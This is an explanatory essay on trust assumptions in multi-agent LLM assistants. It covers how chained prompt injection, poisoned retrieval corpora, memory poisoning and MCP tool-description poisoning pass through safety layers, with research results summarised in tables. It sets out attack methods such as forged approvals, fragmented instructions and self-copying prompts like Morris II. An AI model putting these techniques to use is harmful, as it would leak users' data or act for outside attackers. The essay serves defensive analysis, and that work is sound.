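# Trust assumptions in multi-component LLM systems and how chained prompt injection breaks them

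## How LLM systems are assembled, and the argument that they are safe

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. Most products built on an LLM now include other components as well. An office assistant, for example, connects a model to a search index, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools that send mail or query a database. These components work together mainly by passing text to one another. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer.

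Designers know about the attack and argue that their products withstand it. Their argument depends on assumptions about which text deserves trust, and judging those assumptions requires knowing how the parts fit together.

### How a request travels

One example is an assistant made up of three agents, each a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The retrieval agent can read a shared folder. The mail agent can send messages from the user's account. The orchestrator divides the task and hands the parts to the other two. The user asks the assistant to summarise this week's project notes and mail the summary to a colleague. Employees wrote nine of the ten files in the folder, and an outside contractor wrote the tenth.

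A component is any part of the system that passes text on, including these agents, search tools, memory stores and filters.

The orchestrator's model starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and tools, followed by the user's request. A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Software around the model labels each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool, to show who wrote it.

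The agent then works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits into six steps. The agent receives its prompts. It may fetch passages from a document store, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it may reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the arguments to use. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back into the context, and the loop resumes at the retrieval step. The model only writes text, so it can affect anything else, such as a mailbox, only through the software that acts on that text.

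A memory store saves text from one session and puts it into the context of another, perhaps weeks later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's inputs as user instructions, tool outputs, memory retrievals and messages from other agents. All of these enter the same context.

A conventional program receives different kinds of input through separate channels. An LLM agent keeps everything in one sequence, with separators between the pieces. Wang and colleagues sort the pieces by how far the research literature trusts them. System and user prompts count as trusted and tool results as untrusted. Document stores count as partly trusted, because most researchers assume they are clean but some attacks begin there. These categories depend on how the text reaches the agent, so the contractor's file is untrusted if a file-reading tool fetches it but partly trusted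 if somebody has loaded it into the document store.

Delegation also uses the tool mechanism. The orchestrator calls the retrieval agent as it would any other tool, sending a request in plain language and getting text back. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement and describes how the agent receiving a request treats the agent that sent it as its user. In the example, a sentence from the contractor's file reaches the retrieval agent as tool output and returns to the orchestrator, inside the summary, as tool output again. When the orchestrator puts the summary into its request to the mail agent, the same sentence, with its wording unchanged, arrives with the role of user.

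The components often exchange free text. Ten of the 15 academic designs for LLM trading systems in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) pass free text between roles.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read the web page open in the user's browser, and text on that page invisible to human visitors could steer it. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the victim. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned document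 can compromise every user whose application retrieves it.

The weakness lies in how a model handles text. A database can keep a query separate from the values a user types into a web form, so it never runs those values as commands. A model has no such separation, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text before it, including both the developer's instructions and the contractor's notes. David C recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a term from the era of timesharing computers.

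Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which happened at a timesharing company named Tymshare. The company's compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save those statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

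The compiler acted on the user's behalf using its own permission, not the user's. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its invoker's, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Hardy adds that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The same problem can arise in LLM products. A hostile file can do little damage through an assistant that only summarises files for its user, but it can do more once somebody adds a mail tool.

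Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file but has none for the billing file, so the user can't trick the compiler into overwriting it. David C doubts that a similar fix is possible inside a language model. A classical deputy is confused because of a design mistake that engineers can fix, but David C calls a model "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit the damage its confusion can do.

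### Chains of trust, with and without checks

Computing has long used chains of trust, in which each component relies on the one before it and every link is verified. Under the *chain of trust* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each software module in a boot process must measure the next before handing over control. The certificates behind secure websites follow a similar scheme. According to NIST's *Certificate Chain* entry, the receiver checks the signature on each certificate against the authority that issued it, up to a root authority.

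Bottlerocket is a Linux system for running containers, and its *Chain of Trust* page describes how it verifies each stage of startup. A small first-stage program uses stored certificates to verify the boot loader. The boot loader verifies the signature on its own configuration file, then calls the first-stage program to verify the kernel. The configuration file also contains a cryptographic hash that lets the kernel detect any change to the main file system. If any check fails, the machine does not start.

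*Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* distinguishes secure boot from *measured boot*, a weaker variant that takes a fingerprint of the next program, stores it somewhere safe, and runs the program without verifying it. An administrator can compare the fingerprints afterwards.

In LLM pipelines, later components often implicitly accept the outputs of earlier ones without checking them independently. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls this trust inheritance. In the running example, the orchestrator receives a summary and bases its plan on it. If the system keeps a log, it has something like measured boot. An investigator can work out afterwards why the mail went to the wrong address, but the log does not stop the mail from being sent.

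Signing messages between agents gives only limited protection. A signature shows that the retrieval agent produced the summary and that nobody altered it on the way, but a faithful summary of a hostile file would also have a valid signature. Secure boot works because someone approved the exact bytes in advance, whereas nobody can approve a summary before a model writes it.

### Four premises

The case for the safety of the assistant runs like this:

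1. Retrieved content is safe.
2. If some of it is not, the model treats it as data, because its role marks it as data.
3. If the model obeys it anyway, the split context keeps it away from the component that has the authority to do harm.
4. A component's output deserves as much trust as the component.

In the example, the first premise is that the folder can be trusted because only staff and vetted contractors can write to it. The second relies on the instruction hierarchy, which developers train models to follow. It ranks system text above user text and user text above tool output, so an order in the contractor's file ranks lowest and should have no force. The third depends on a split context, a design that separates trusted from untrusted text with markers in one prompt or with separate model calls. Here the text is split between two agents. The retrieval agent reads the file but cannot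 send mail, and the mail agent, which can, never opens the file.

These three premises work as successive fallbacks. The second matters only when the first has failed, and the third only when both have, so harm requires all three to fail on the same text. Showing that one premise is sometimes false therefore does not refute the argument. A designer can admit that hostile files sometimes get into shared folders and that models sometimes obey them, and still have a reasonable case.

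The first three premises describe what happens when one model reads one context. The assistant has three contexts, and Premise 4, which designers seldom write down, is needed to justify the step from each to the next. It lets the orchestrator rely on the summary because the retrieval agent is part of the system. Even if the company chose the agent, configured it and gave it an honest task, that is not evidence about the contractor's file. If the premise is false, a mail agent that perfectly separates trusted from untrusted text can still receive the contractor's words on the trusted side. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering.

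An experiment by Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, separates premise 4 from premise 2. In their four-agent pipeline, a Supervisor passed tasks to a Researcher, the Researcher sent its findings to a Validator for approval, and an Executor then acted on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each, and attacked the pipeline in two ways.

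In the first attack, they replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that forged approvals. With no further checks in place, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. This shows that the Executor did whatever came with an approval attached, which is premise 4 in its simplest form. The result doesn't measure how easily a language model can be tricked, because the routine never called one.

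In the second attack, the forged approval was in a document that the Researcher retrieved, and a working Validator read the Researcher's summary of it. The Validator let no unsafe tasks through, but it also blocked 59% of the legitimate ones, and it seems to have treated the forged claim as a warning sign. Safin and colleagues tested only one model and did not search for a wording that would beat it, so the result may not hold for other models or wordings.

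They also tested signed approvals against an attacker who had obtained the signing key. A pipeline that checked only the signature did no better than one with no checks. A separate policy stopped the unsafe tasks by checking the proposed action itself, regardless of who had approved it.

### Injection chaining

Injection chaining is an attack in which injected text, or its effect, passes through several components, each of which accepts it from the one before. Suppose the contractor's file contains an instruction to send the project notes to an outside address. The retrieval agent carries the instruction into its summary, and the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to the mail agent. The mail agent treats the request as coming from its user and sends the notes.

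The words "or its effect" matter in that definition because the instruction may never leave the retrieval agent's context. It may only lead that agent to report, falsely, that the contractor is on the distribution list. The orchestrator then receives a claim with no command in it and bases an otherwise sensible plan on it. A filter between the two agents that looks for planted instructions would find nothing to remove.

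Each step in such an attack can be an action the component is authorised to take. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a general property of attacks on agents, in which the harm comes from the combination of authorised actions and no single action need be harmful. The steps can also be far apart in time. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and influences an unrelated session weeks later. Chained attacks also work on commercial software. The most famous example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal files.

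Writers often confuse injection chaining with several other attacks that resemble it or occur alongside it. Willison (2024), a programmer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse, whereas injection gets an outsider's instruction into the model's context. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate stages of an attack that often occur together, and they note that injection alone may be enough when the planted instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. In the example, sending project notes by email is the assistant's job, so the attacker has no refusal to overcome.

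Multi-turn persuasion is a form of jailbreaking in which an attacker gradually shifts a model's behaviour over a long conversation. Unlike the contractor, who wrote one file and left, this attacker is present throughout and can react to each reply.

An ordinary exploit chain combines software defects that vendors can patch, such as a memory error in one program and a weak password in the next. Brodt and colleagues exclude memory-corruption bugs from their account of prompt-based attacks because no prompt starts them and they do not exploit the model. In injection chaining, the components may all be working as their makers intended. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* makes this point about agent worms, which exploit instruction following, a feature that makes agents useful and that no patch removes.

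Self-copying prompts are the most closely related attack, and the best-known example is Morris II, a research demonstration against email assistants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the Morris II prompt into a jailbreak, an instruction to reproduce the prompt in the output, and a harmful task. An assistant stores the incoming message, later retrieves it and writes it into an outgoing one, and the recipient's assistant does the same. In a closed test with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, the prompt copied itself and carried out its harmful task nearly every time over 20 hops with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are old, and the test showed that the attack was feasible but did not document a worm spreading on public mail systems.

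A self-copying prompt that moves between components is a case of injection chaining, but chaining does not require copying. The false entry on the distribution list, for example, works without copying anything. Copying does seem to help the attacker. *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested prompts that spread among the agents of a single system and found that self-replicating attacks outperformed non-replicating ones in most scenarios.

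### What three layers are worth

Because the first three premises are fallbacks, it is natural to multiply their failure rates. Suppose each protection lets through 10% of attack attempts, a figure researchers call the attack success rate. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get past all three, so the system looks much safer than any single protection.

Schneider (2026), in *From LLM to agentic AI*, a security consultant's guide, recommends exactly this kind of layering and specifies "multiple independent security controls". The word "independent" carries the whole calculation. Without it, the correct expression is

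P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first did) × P(third fails, given that both did).

The two later terms can take any value up to 1. If every text that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, the result is 10%, and the second and third layers add no protection. As an intermediate case, suppose that a text that gets past one layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others. The table gives the outcome for 10,000 hostile files.

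| How the failures are related | Share that gets through | Files out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 10 |
| Each later layer fails half the time once the earlier ones have | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% | 250 |
| One text defeats all three | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 10% | 1,000 |

There is good reason to expect the lower rows. David C lists three popular defences: software that detects injected instructions, training that teaches models to give real instructions priority, and markers that show a model which text is data. All three try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one. A phrasing that blurs the distinction well enough to get past one defence has a fair chance of getting past the others. Their failures overlap even more when the same model does several jobs.

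Safin and colleagues added an Observer to their pipeline because the Validator was blocking legitimate tasks. The Observer, another call to the same model, read the Researcher's summary first and cut out any forged approval. It removed the forged claim in 97% of attacked trials, and the share of legitimate tasks that the pipeline blocked fell from 49% to 7%. But the Validator, which had approved none of the unsafe tasks before, now approved 4.2% of them. They attribute this to the removal of the crude forgery, which had made the Validator more likely to reject a task. The increase amounts to only about three trials in 72, and the separate policy check still stopped those tasks. Even so, adding the Observer changed the Validator's failure rate, so the two layers were not independent.

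Chu argues that a control at one architectural level cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming web pages does nothing about an instruction already in the memory store, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the multiplication.

An attacker's success rate can also exceed 10%, because that figure is an average over the texts the tester tried, and attackers do not pick at random from that collection. An adaptive attack, which is revised against the particular model or defence it targets, can raise each of the three rates even without any correlation between them. Repetition also helps the attacker. At 0.1% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and at 10%, seven attempts give a better than even chance.

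### The least-trusted-input rule

An alternative to premise 4 is that a result is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. The summary in the example draws on nine employees' files and one contractor's, so under this rule it deserves only as much trust as the contractor. The same limit applies to the plan the orchestrator makes after reading the summary, and to the request that reaches the mail agent.

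If *t* is trust, premise 4 sets *t*(output) = *t*(component), while the rule sets *t*(output) ≤ the minimum of *t*(component) and *t*(each input). The two agree only when every input is at least as trustworthy as the component, which is rare for a component whose purpose is to read other people's documents. Everything in the context is an input. The contractor's file therefore counts even if the summary mentions nothing from it, since it may have influenced what the model included from the other nine.

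David C borrows a version of the rule from an exchange between two developers on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model that has just read a stranger's email should therefore not operate the user's mail account, since few people would let the stranger operate it. The idea has a precedent in earlier formal work. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, mathematically defines freedom from confused-deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted input does not influence trusted results.

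Trust can rise again only through a check that does not depend on the text's description of itself. In secure boot, for example, firmware starts out untrusted and becomes trusted when it passes verification. In the assistant, the check could be a person who reads the outgoing mail and its recipient list, or a program that accepts only addresses from the user's contacts. To apply the rule, a system also needs a record of where each piece of text came from and what it was derived from (its provenance), which a summary in plain prose does not include.

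The objection to the rule is that, applied strictly, it blocks work the user asked for. The assistant loses the mail tool as soon as the retrieval agent opens the contractor's file, even though the user asked it to read the notes and then send something. Wang and colleagues call tasks *context-dependent* when the agent may choose its actions based on what it finds along the way, and they criticise existing benchmarks for mostly omitting such tasks. Many defences score well on those benchmarks by suppressing what the agent reads. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that depended on what the agent read, none was at once trustworthy, useful and fast.

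## The first assumption: retrieved content is safe

People who build these systems think that the text their own system retrieves is safe, usually for a reason, though few of them think that all text is safe. Their reasons differ, and who can write the text differs with the reason.

| Reason for trusting the text | Who can write it | How outside text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | Whoever runs the page, and anyone who can post on it | The agent opens the page or file that the user named |
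| It ranked as relevant | Anyone with a document in the index | The document resembles the question |
| The system wrote it earlier | The model, working from whatever it had read | A memory store saves notes on a session that included outside text |
| It describes an approved tool | Whoever runs the tool's server | The description enters the context along with the tool |
| A filter passed it | Anyone whose text the filter misses | The text looks harmless on its own |
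| It sits in the organisation's own store | Staff, contractors and automated imports | Uploads, reviews, support tickets and copied web pages |

Doubts about most of these reasons go back to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. They wrote that people had until then assumed the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. They listed other ways an attacker can deliver text to a model, such as leaving it where a search will find it, sending it by email, or hiding it in a code library that a programming assistant reads. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text themselves, so even a user's own message may contain someone else's words. Some products of the time filtered what users typed but not the text they retrieved.

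### Text the user asked for

A user who asks for a summary of a web page has chosen the page but has not read it, so they cannot vouch for its contents. The resulting risk depends partly on how many pages contain injections.

The best count of injections on the web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. This low rate is the strongest evidence for the assumption, because it means that nearly everything an agent reads on the web is harmless.

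Most of the injections they found were also fairly mild. Site operators had placed 81% of those in Common Crawl. Across Common Crawl and two smaller collections, injections commonly aimed to spoil the output of AI scrapers, forbid the reuse of content or expose bots. Only 13 of 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets or system prompts. People who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisers, had placed 18% of the Common Crawl injections, and commenters 2%, so a page can contain injections even if its operator is honest. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the injected pages to summarise, in four formats each, the models followed the injection in under 2% of trials.

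The format made a difference. Models followed 3.9% of injections in pages reduced to plain text, against 1.1% when they saw the page's HTML code. Many of these injections rely on styling to hide them from human readers, and the code shows that somebody hid them. Converting a page to plain text, a routine step before indexing, removes that clue. (The comparison flatters HTML a little, because long pages overflowed some models' contexts and produced errors instead of answers.)

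Google searched the same archive in 2026, using monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notes meant to improve AI summaries, traps for scrapers, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no underlying count, so the rise may have started from a very small base.

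*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten injections found on live sites. One specified every detail of a payment for any agent with access to a payment account to make. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers this investigation and Google's, and reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. That matches Google's account, which mentions few advanced attacks. Sewani was more concerned and thought that templates shared between sites suggested organised tooling. But reuse is weak evidence of that. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but five of the ten most common appeared on only one or two hosts.

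Some attempts show signs of more serious intent. *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement that contained hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer.

These counts are all minimums, because the searches relied on known phrases, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a site can show an injection to AI agents while showing everyone else a clean page. The low average of eight pages per million is also a poor guide to the risk for a chosen target, because someone who wants to attack one company will put the text where that company's assistant will read it.

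### Text that ranked as relevant

A typical retriever converts the question and every stored passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and returns the *k* passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. The score of a passage *T* for a question *Q* is

sim(*f*(*Q*), *f*(*T*)),

where *f* produces the vectors and sim measures their closeness. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote *T* or on whether it is true. An attacker who can guess the question can therefore write a passage that scores higher than the honest ones.

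The retriever returns a fixed number of passages, *k*, often five or ten, so a planted passage that is retrieved also pushes a genuine one out. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that this damage occurs before the model follows any instruction. Getting the planted passage retrieved may be the hardest part of the attack. In tests reported in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a single optimised text, once retrieved, could consistently take over both question-answering systems and agents.

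*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems run by agents, repeats the much-quoted figure that an attacker needs five documents for a 90% success rate. In newer experiments, the attacker plants only one document per question, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing how many genuine passages the planted documents had to compete with.

| Experiment and question set | Genuine passages in the index | Share of attacked questions that got the attacker's answer |
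|---|---|---|
| ToxicRAG, Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% |
| ToxicRAG, HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% |
| ToxicRAG, MS MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% |
| SilentRetrieval, Natural Questions | 361,000 | 57.5% |
| SilentRetrieval, MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 54.8% |

The top three rows come from *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models. The full question sets come with millions of documents, but Lu and colleagues indexed only the ones linked to their 100 chosen questions. They added 100 planted documents, one per question, so the attacker wrote nearly half of the index for Natural Questions. A figure of 91% under those conditions doesn't indicate the risk in a company's document store.

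*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests scale better. On MS MARCO, the planted documents made up less than 0.1% of the index, and the attack still succeeded on more than half of the questions. However, the attacker had full access to the retriever while writing the documents. With retrievers the attacker had not seen, planted documents reached the top ten for 65% of questions on average, compared with 81% to 85% with full access. The model was also small and dated from 2023 (Llama-2-7B).

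Qian also reran PoisonedRAG, an older attack with a reported success rate of 97% using five documents per question. Qian used one document and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, and success fell to 48%. The new test probably explains part of the drop, because the original counted any response that contained the attacker's answer.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) used that looser test, which also counts some responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. Its experiment is still useful because it includes more recent models. The attacker could add one document of at most 100 words and knew the question and its correct answer, but nothing about the system. The paper tested five attacks on questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. With GPT-5.5, the most effective attack put the false answer into 76%, 91% and 69% of responses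 on the three question sets.

Newer models were not always safer. The bluntest attack succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2, against 36% to 59% with the older GPT-4o. One reason may be that retrieval is meant to let documents override what a model learned in training. For example, a company wants its assistant to use the new price list instead of last year's. Zhurekbay and colleagues note that attackers exploit this same reliance on documents.

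Lu and colleagues planted documents that contain no instructions, only false statements. The fallback in premise 2, that the model will treat retrieved text as data, does not stop this attack, because the model already treats the false statements as data.

### Text the system wrote itself

A system writes its memory notes from whatever is in its context, so they can contain untrusted text. The notes still seem trustworthy because the system wrote them, and a sentence from a stranger's email can later be retrieved as a fact about the user. Greshake and colleagues anticipated that an injection could survive between sessions by causing the system to copy it into memory.

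*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates how the user wants invoices handled. An agent without memory might send one invoice to the wrong person. An agent that stores the claim as a preference may misdirect every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

They measured the effect by running an agent through sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a fresh context for each task and a shared memory. They added one malicious text to one tool result during the first task and did not intervene again. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they repeated the 93 sequences with each of five open-source memory systems. The table shows how often the system stored the text in some form, how often it retrieved the text in later tasks, and in how many sequences the agent did what the attacker wanted in at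 least one later task. For the last column, they had another model revise the text based on practice runs with each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Sequences with later harm | The same, with revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
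| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

No system was immune, but their vulnerability varied widely, partly as a side effect of designs that aren't security checks. Mem0 has a model extract facts from each session, which seems to lose some of the malicious text. Graphiti usually stored the text but returned only short statements of how things are related, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those statements left out the attack.

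A test that stops after the first task would miss much of this. With the revised text, agents using Graphiti obeyed the attacker during the first task in only 4% of sequences, which would make the attack look nearly harmless, but 30% of sequences went wrong later. The two figures are not directly comparable because later tasks give the attacker more chances.

An agent that obeys the malicious text may also save a note about what it did, so the next session finds both the original text and what looks like a precedent. Yang and colleagues suspect that this makes the instruction more convincing. A long history of ordinary conversation makes the attack less effective, because the malicious note competes with more entries when the system searches its memory. In a separate set of runs with mixed tasks, Letta showed no later harm after about 50 harmless sessions, while the other four systems still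 showed some in 13% to 45% of runs. That harm affected at most about 5% of later tasks.

Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes outside content that led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that write and retrieve memories freely do better at long tasks but give attackers more openings, so saving less would make them safer but worse at those tasks.

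### Descriptions of approved tools

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools since late 2024, each tool's server supplies a plain-language description of what the tool does, and the agent's software adds it to the model's context. Whoever runs the server writes this description. The model processes it as more input text, though designers tend to think of it as documentation.

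*MCPTox* (2025) calls the resulting attack tool poisoning. The attacker writes an instruction into the tool's description and makes it look like a required step in using the tool. The model reads the instruction while planning, before any tool has run, so a filter on tool results will not catch it. When the researchers moved injections written for documents into tool descriptions, the injections' success rate fell sharply. A good score on ordinary injection tests is therefore weak evidence of resistance to tool poisoning, which needs separate tests with injections written for tool descriptions.

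Reviewing the description before approving the tool is sensible but has two gaps. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), attackers can use characters that human reviewers cannot see, and they can hide instructions in the notes on a tool's parameters as well as in its main description. The protocol also does not tie an approval to a particular version of the description, so a server that passed an audit in March can send a different one in April.

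Hash checking, a conventional technique also used in secure boot, can address the versioning gap. Because a tool description is fixed text, the agent's software can store a cryptographic hash of the approved version and refuse any other. This doesn't protect against malicious instructions that reviewers missed in the approved version.

### Text that passed a filter

The simplest filter searches for suspicious phrases. Of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, only 12,075, or 43%, were real injections. Sewani explains that security writers quote the same phrases when they warn people about attacks. A company whose document store includes its own security training would have the same problem.

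A trained classifier uses more than phrases to detect injections. Developers train it on labeled examples of injected and harmless text to give each new text a score, and software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents. Other detectors use the protected model's internal activity as it processes the text. The best of these in *Hidden in Memory* had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen injected example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. When detectors were moved from one model to another, the better of two methods gave an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85.

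Because injections are so rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If a classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, then in a million web pages, of which about 8 contain injections, it will flag those 8 and about 10,000 clean ones. Roughly one alarm in 1,250 is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% improves this to about one in 125. People who see that many false alarms tend to raise the threshold or stop looking. Google had a similar problem in its survey and used three stages: a phrase search, then its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, then human reviewers. An assistant answering a question usually cannot wait for human review.

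False alarms can also grow with the amount of text. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tested a detector that estimates which retrieved words led to an answer. When the number of retrieved documents increased from five to 20, the share of poisoned cases it caught rose from 88% to 99%, but its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 85%. Each of those attacks used five planted documents. When only one of five retrieved documents was planted, as the newer attacks intend, the detector caught 10% of poisoned cases.

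Attackers also adapt to filters. EchoLeak got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injections, and attackers who can test their wording against a filter do even better. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that injection is not a problem "you “solve” and move on".

Even a filter that judged every document correctly could not ensure that the context as a whole was safe. In the running example, one file in the shared folder might state that the steering group receives every weekly summary, and another might give a new email address for the group. A perfect filter would pass both files because each statement is ordinary. If the address belongs to an outsider, however, the two together cause the system to send the project notes out of the company. A filter that checks one file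 at a time cannot detect harm that comes from the combination. An attacker can also exploit this gap by dividing an instruction into fragments that mean nothing separately.

This problem is worse in memory systems, because a filter that checks a note when the system saves it cannot account for the notes that will accompany it later. *MemPoison* (2026) compared notes that are harmful by themselves with notes that become harmful in combination, or only when a later situation triggers them. Existing save-time filters were much less effective against the other two kinds.

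Some defences instead compare the retrieved documents with one another. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested two of these. TrustRAG removes passages that conflict with the others or with what the model already knows. RobustRAG splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and takes a vote. Against the bluntest attack on GPT-5.2, TrustRAG reduced the share of Natural Questions that got the false answer from 92% to 76%, and RobustRAG reduced it to 16%.

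The vote works as long as most groups are clean, whatever the planted document contains. But it suits short factual questions better than a request to summarise ten files, where each file should contribute something different. In the steering-group example, no other file mentions the address, so the vote would have no competing answer to count.

### Text in the organisation's own store

A company's own document store may contain files written by outsiders. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points to product reviews and support tickets that feed a chatbot's knowledge base. An attacker who is a customer can plant a document there by writing a review or filing a ticket.

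It may also mean that only a few known people can write to the store. That is a much better reason for trust, because every poisoning experiment described above starts by giving the attacker a way to add text, and write protection removes it. Human review also helps, but less than one might hope. In a small study by Qian, people rated 78% of the fluent planted passages as likely to survive review, compared with 12% for the garbled text of an older attack.

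Curation can make planted records more likely to be retrieved, because it leaves fewer genuine records to compete with them. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) studied a system that looks up existing protein records before designing a new protein. With 712,248 genuine records in the index, planted records aimed at particular requests came up for 58% of requests that followed a standard template and 97% of requests in free wording. Planted records came up more often as the researchers shrank the index towards the size of a small curated one.

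The overall risk is a product:

P(harm) = P(attacker gets text in) × P(system retrieves it, given that it is in) × P(harm, given that the system retrieves it).

Write protection lowers the probability that an attacker's text enters the store, but a smaller index can raise the probability that the text is retrieved once it is there. The trade is usually worth making because a probability cannot exceed 1. A retrieval probability of 0.58 can grow by a factor of at most 1.7, so a store that is ten times harder to get into is still much safer. A small index can help an attack more when its retrieval rate starts low, and a curated store that later loses its write protection is more exposed than its owners may think.

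Lapses are easy to miss because each one is useful to somebody. A team connects the support inbox, or an employee pastes a customer's email into a page of meeting notes. The access log then shows that an employee saved the text, although a customer wrote it. An administrator can still check this reason for trust more directly than the others, by listing every account and automated import that can write to the store and finding out where each gets its text. For the shared folder in the running example, that list includes an outside contractor.

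## The second assumption: a model can tell the roles in its prompt apart

Once the retrieval agent has opened a contractor's file containing a planted instruction, the argument that the assistant is safe then depends on premise 2. Under that premise, the model should treat the instruction as data because the file has the role of tool output.

For that to work, the model has to identify the role of each stretch of text and then act according to that role. Designers have good reason to expect the model to identify the roles correctly, because the prompt labels them in a form that outsiders can't forge.

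### How a prompt marks roles

Software joins the pieces of a prompt into one sequence using a set of rules called a chat template. The template marks where each message starts and ends with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose. The role's name usually follows the opening marker as an ordinary word. Each model family has its own markers, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

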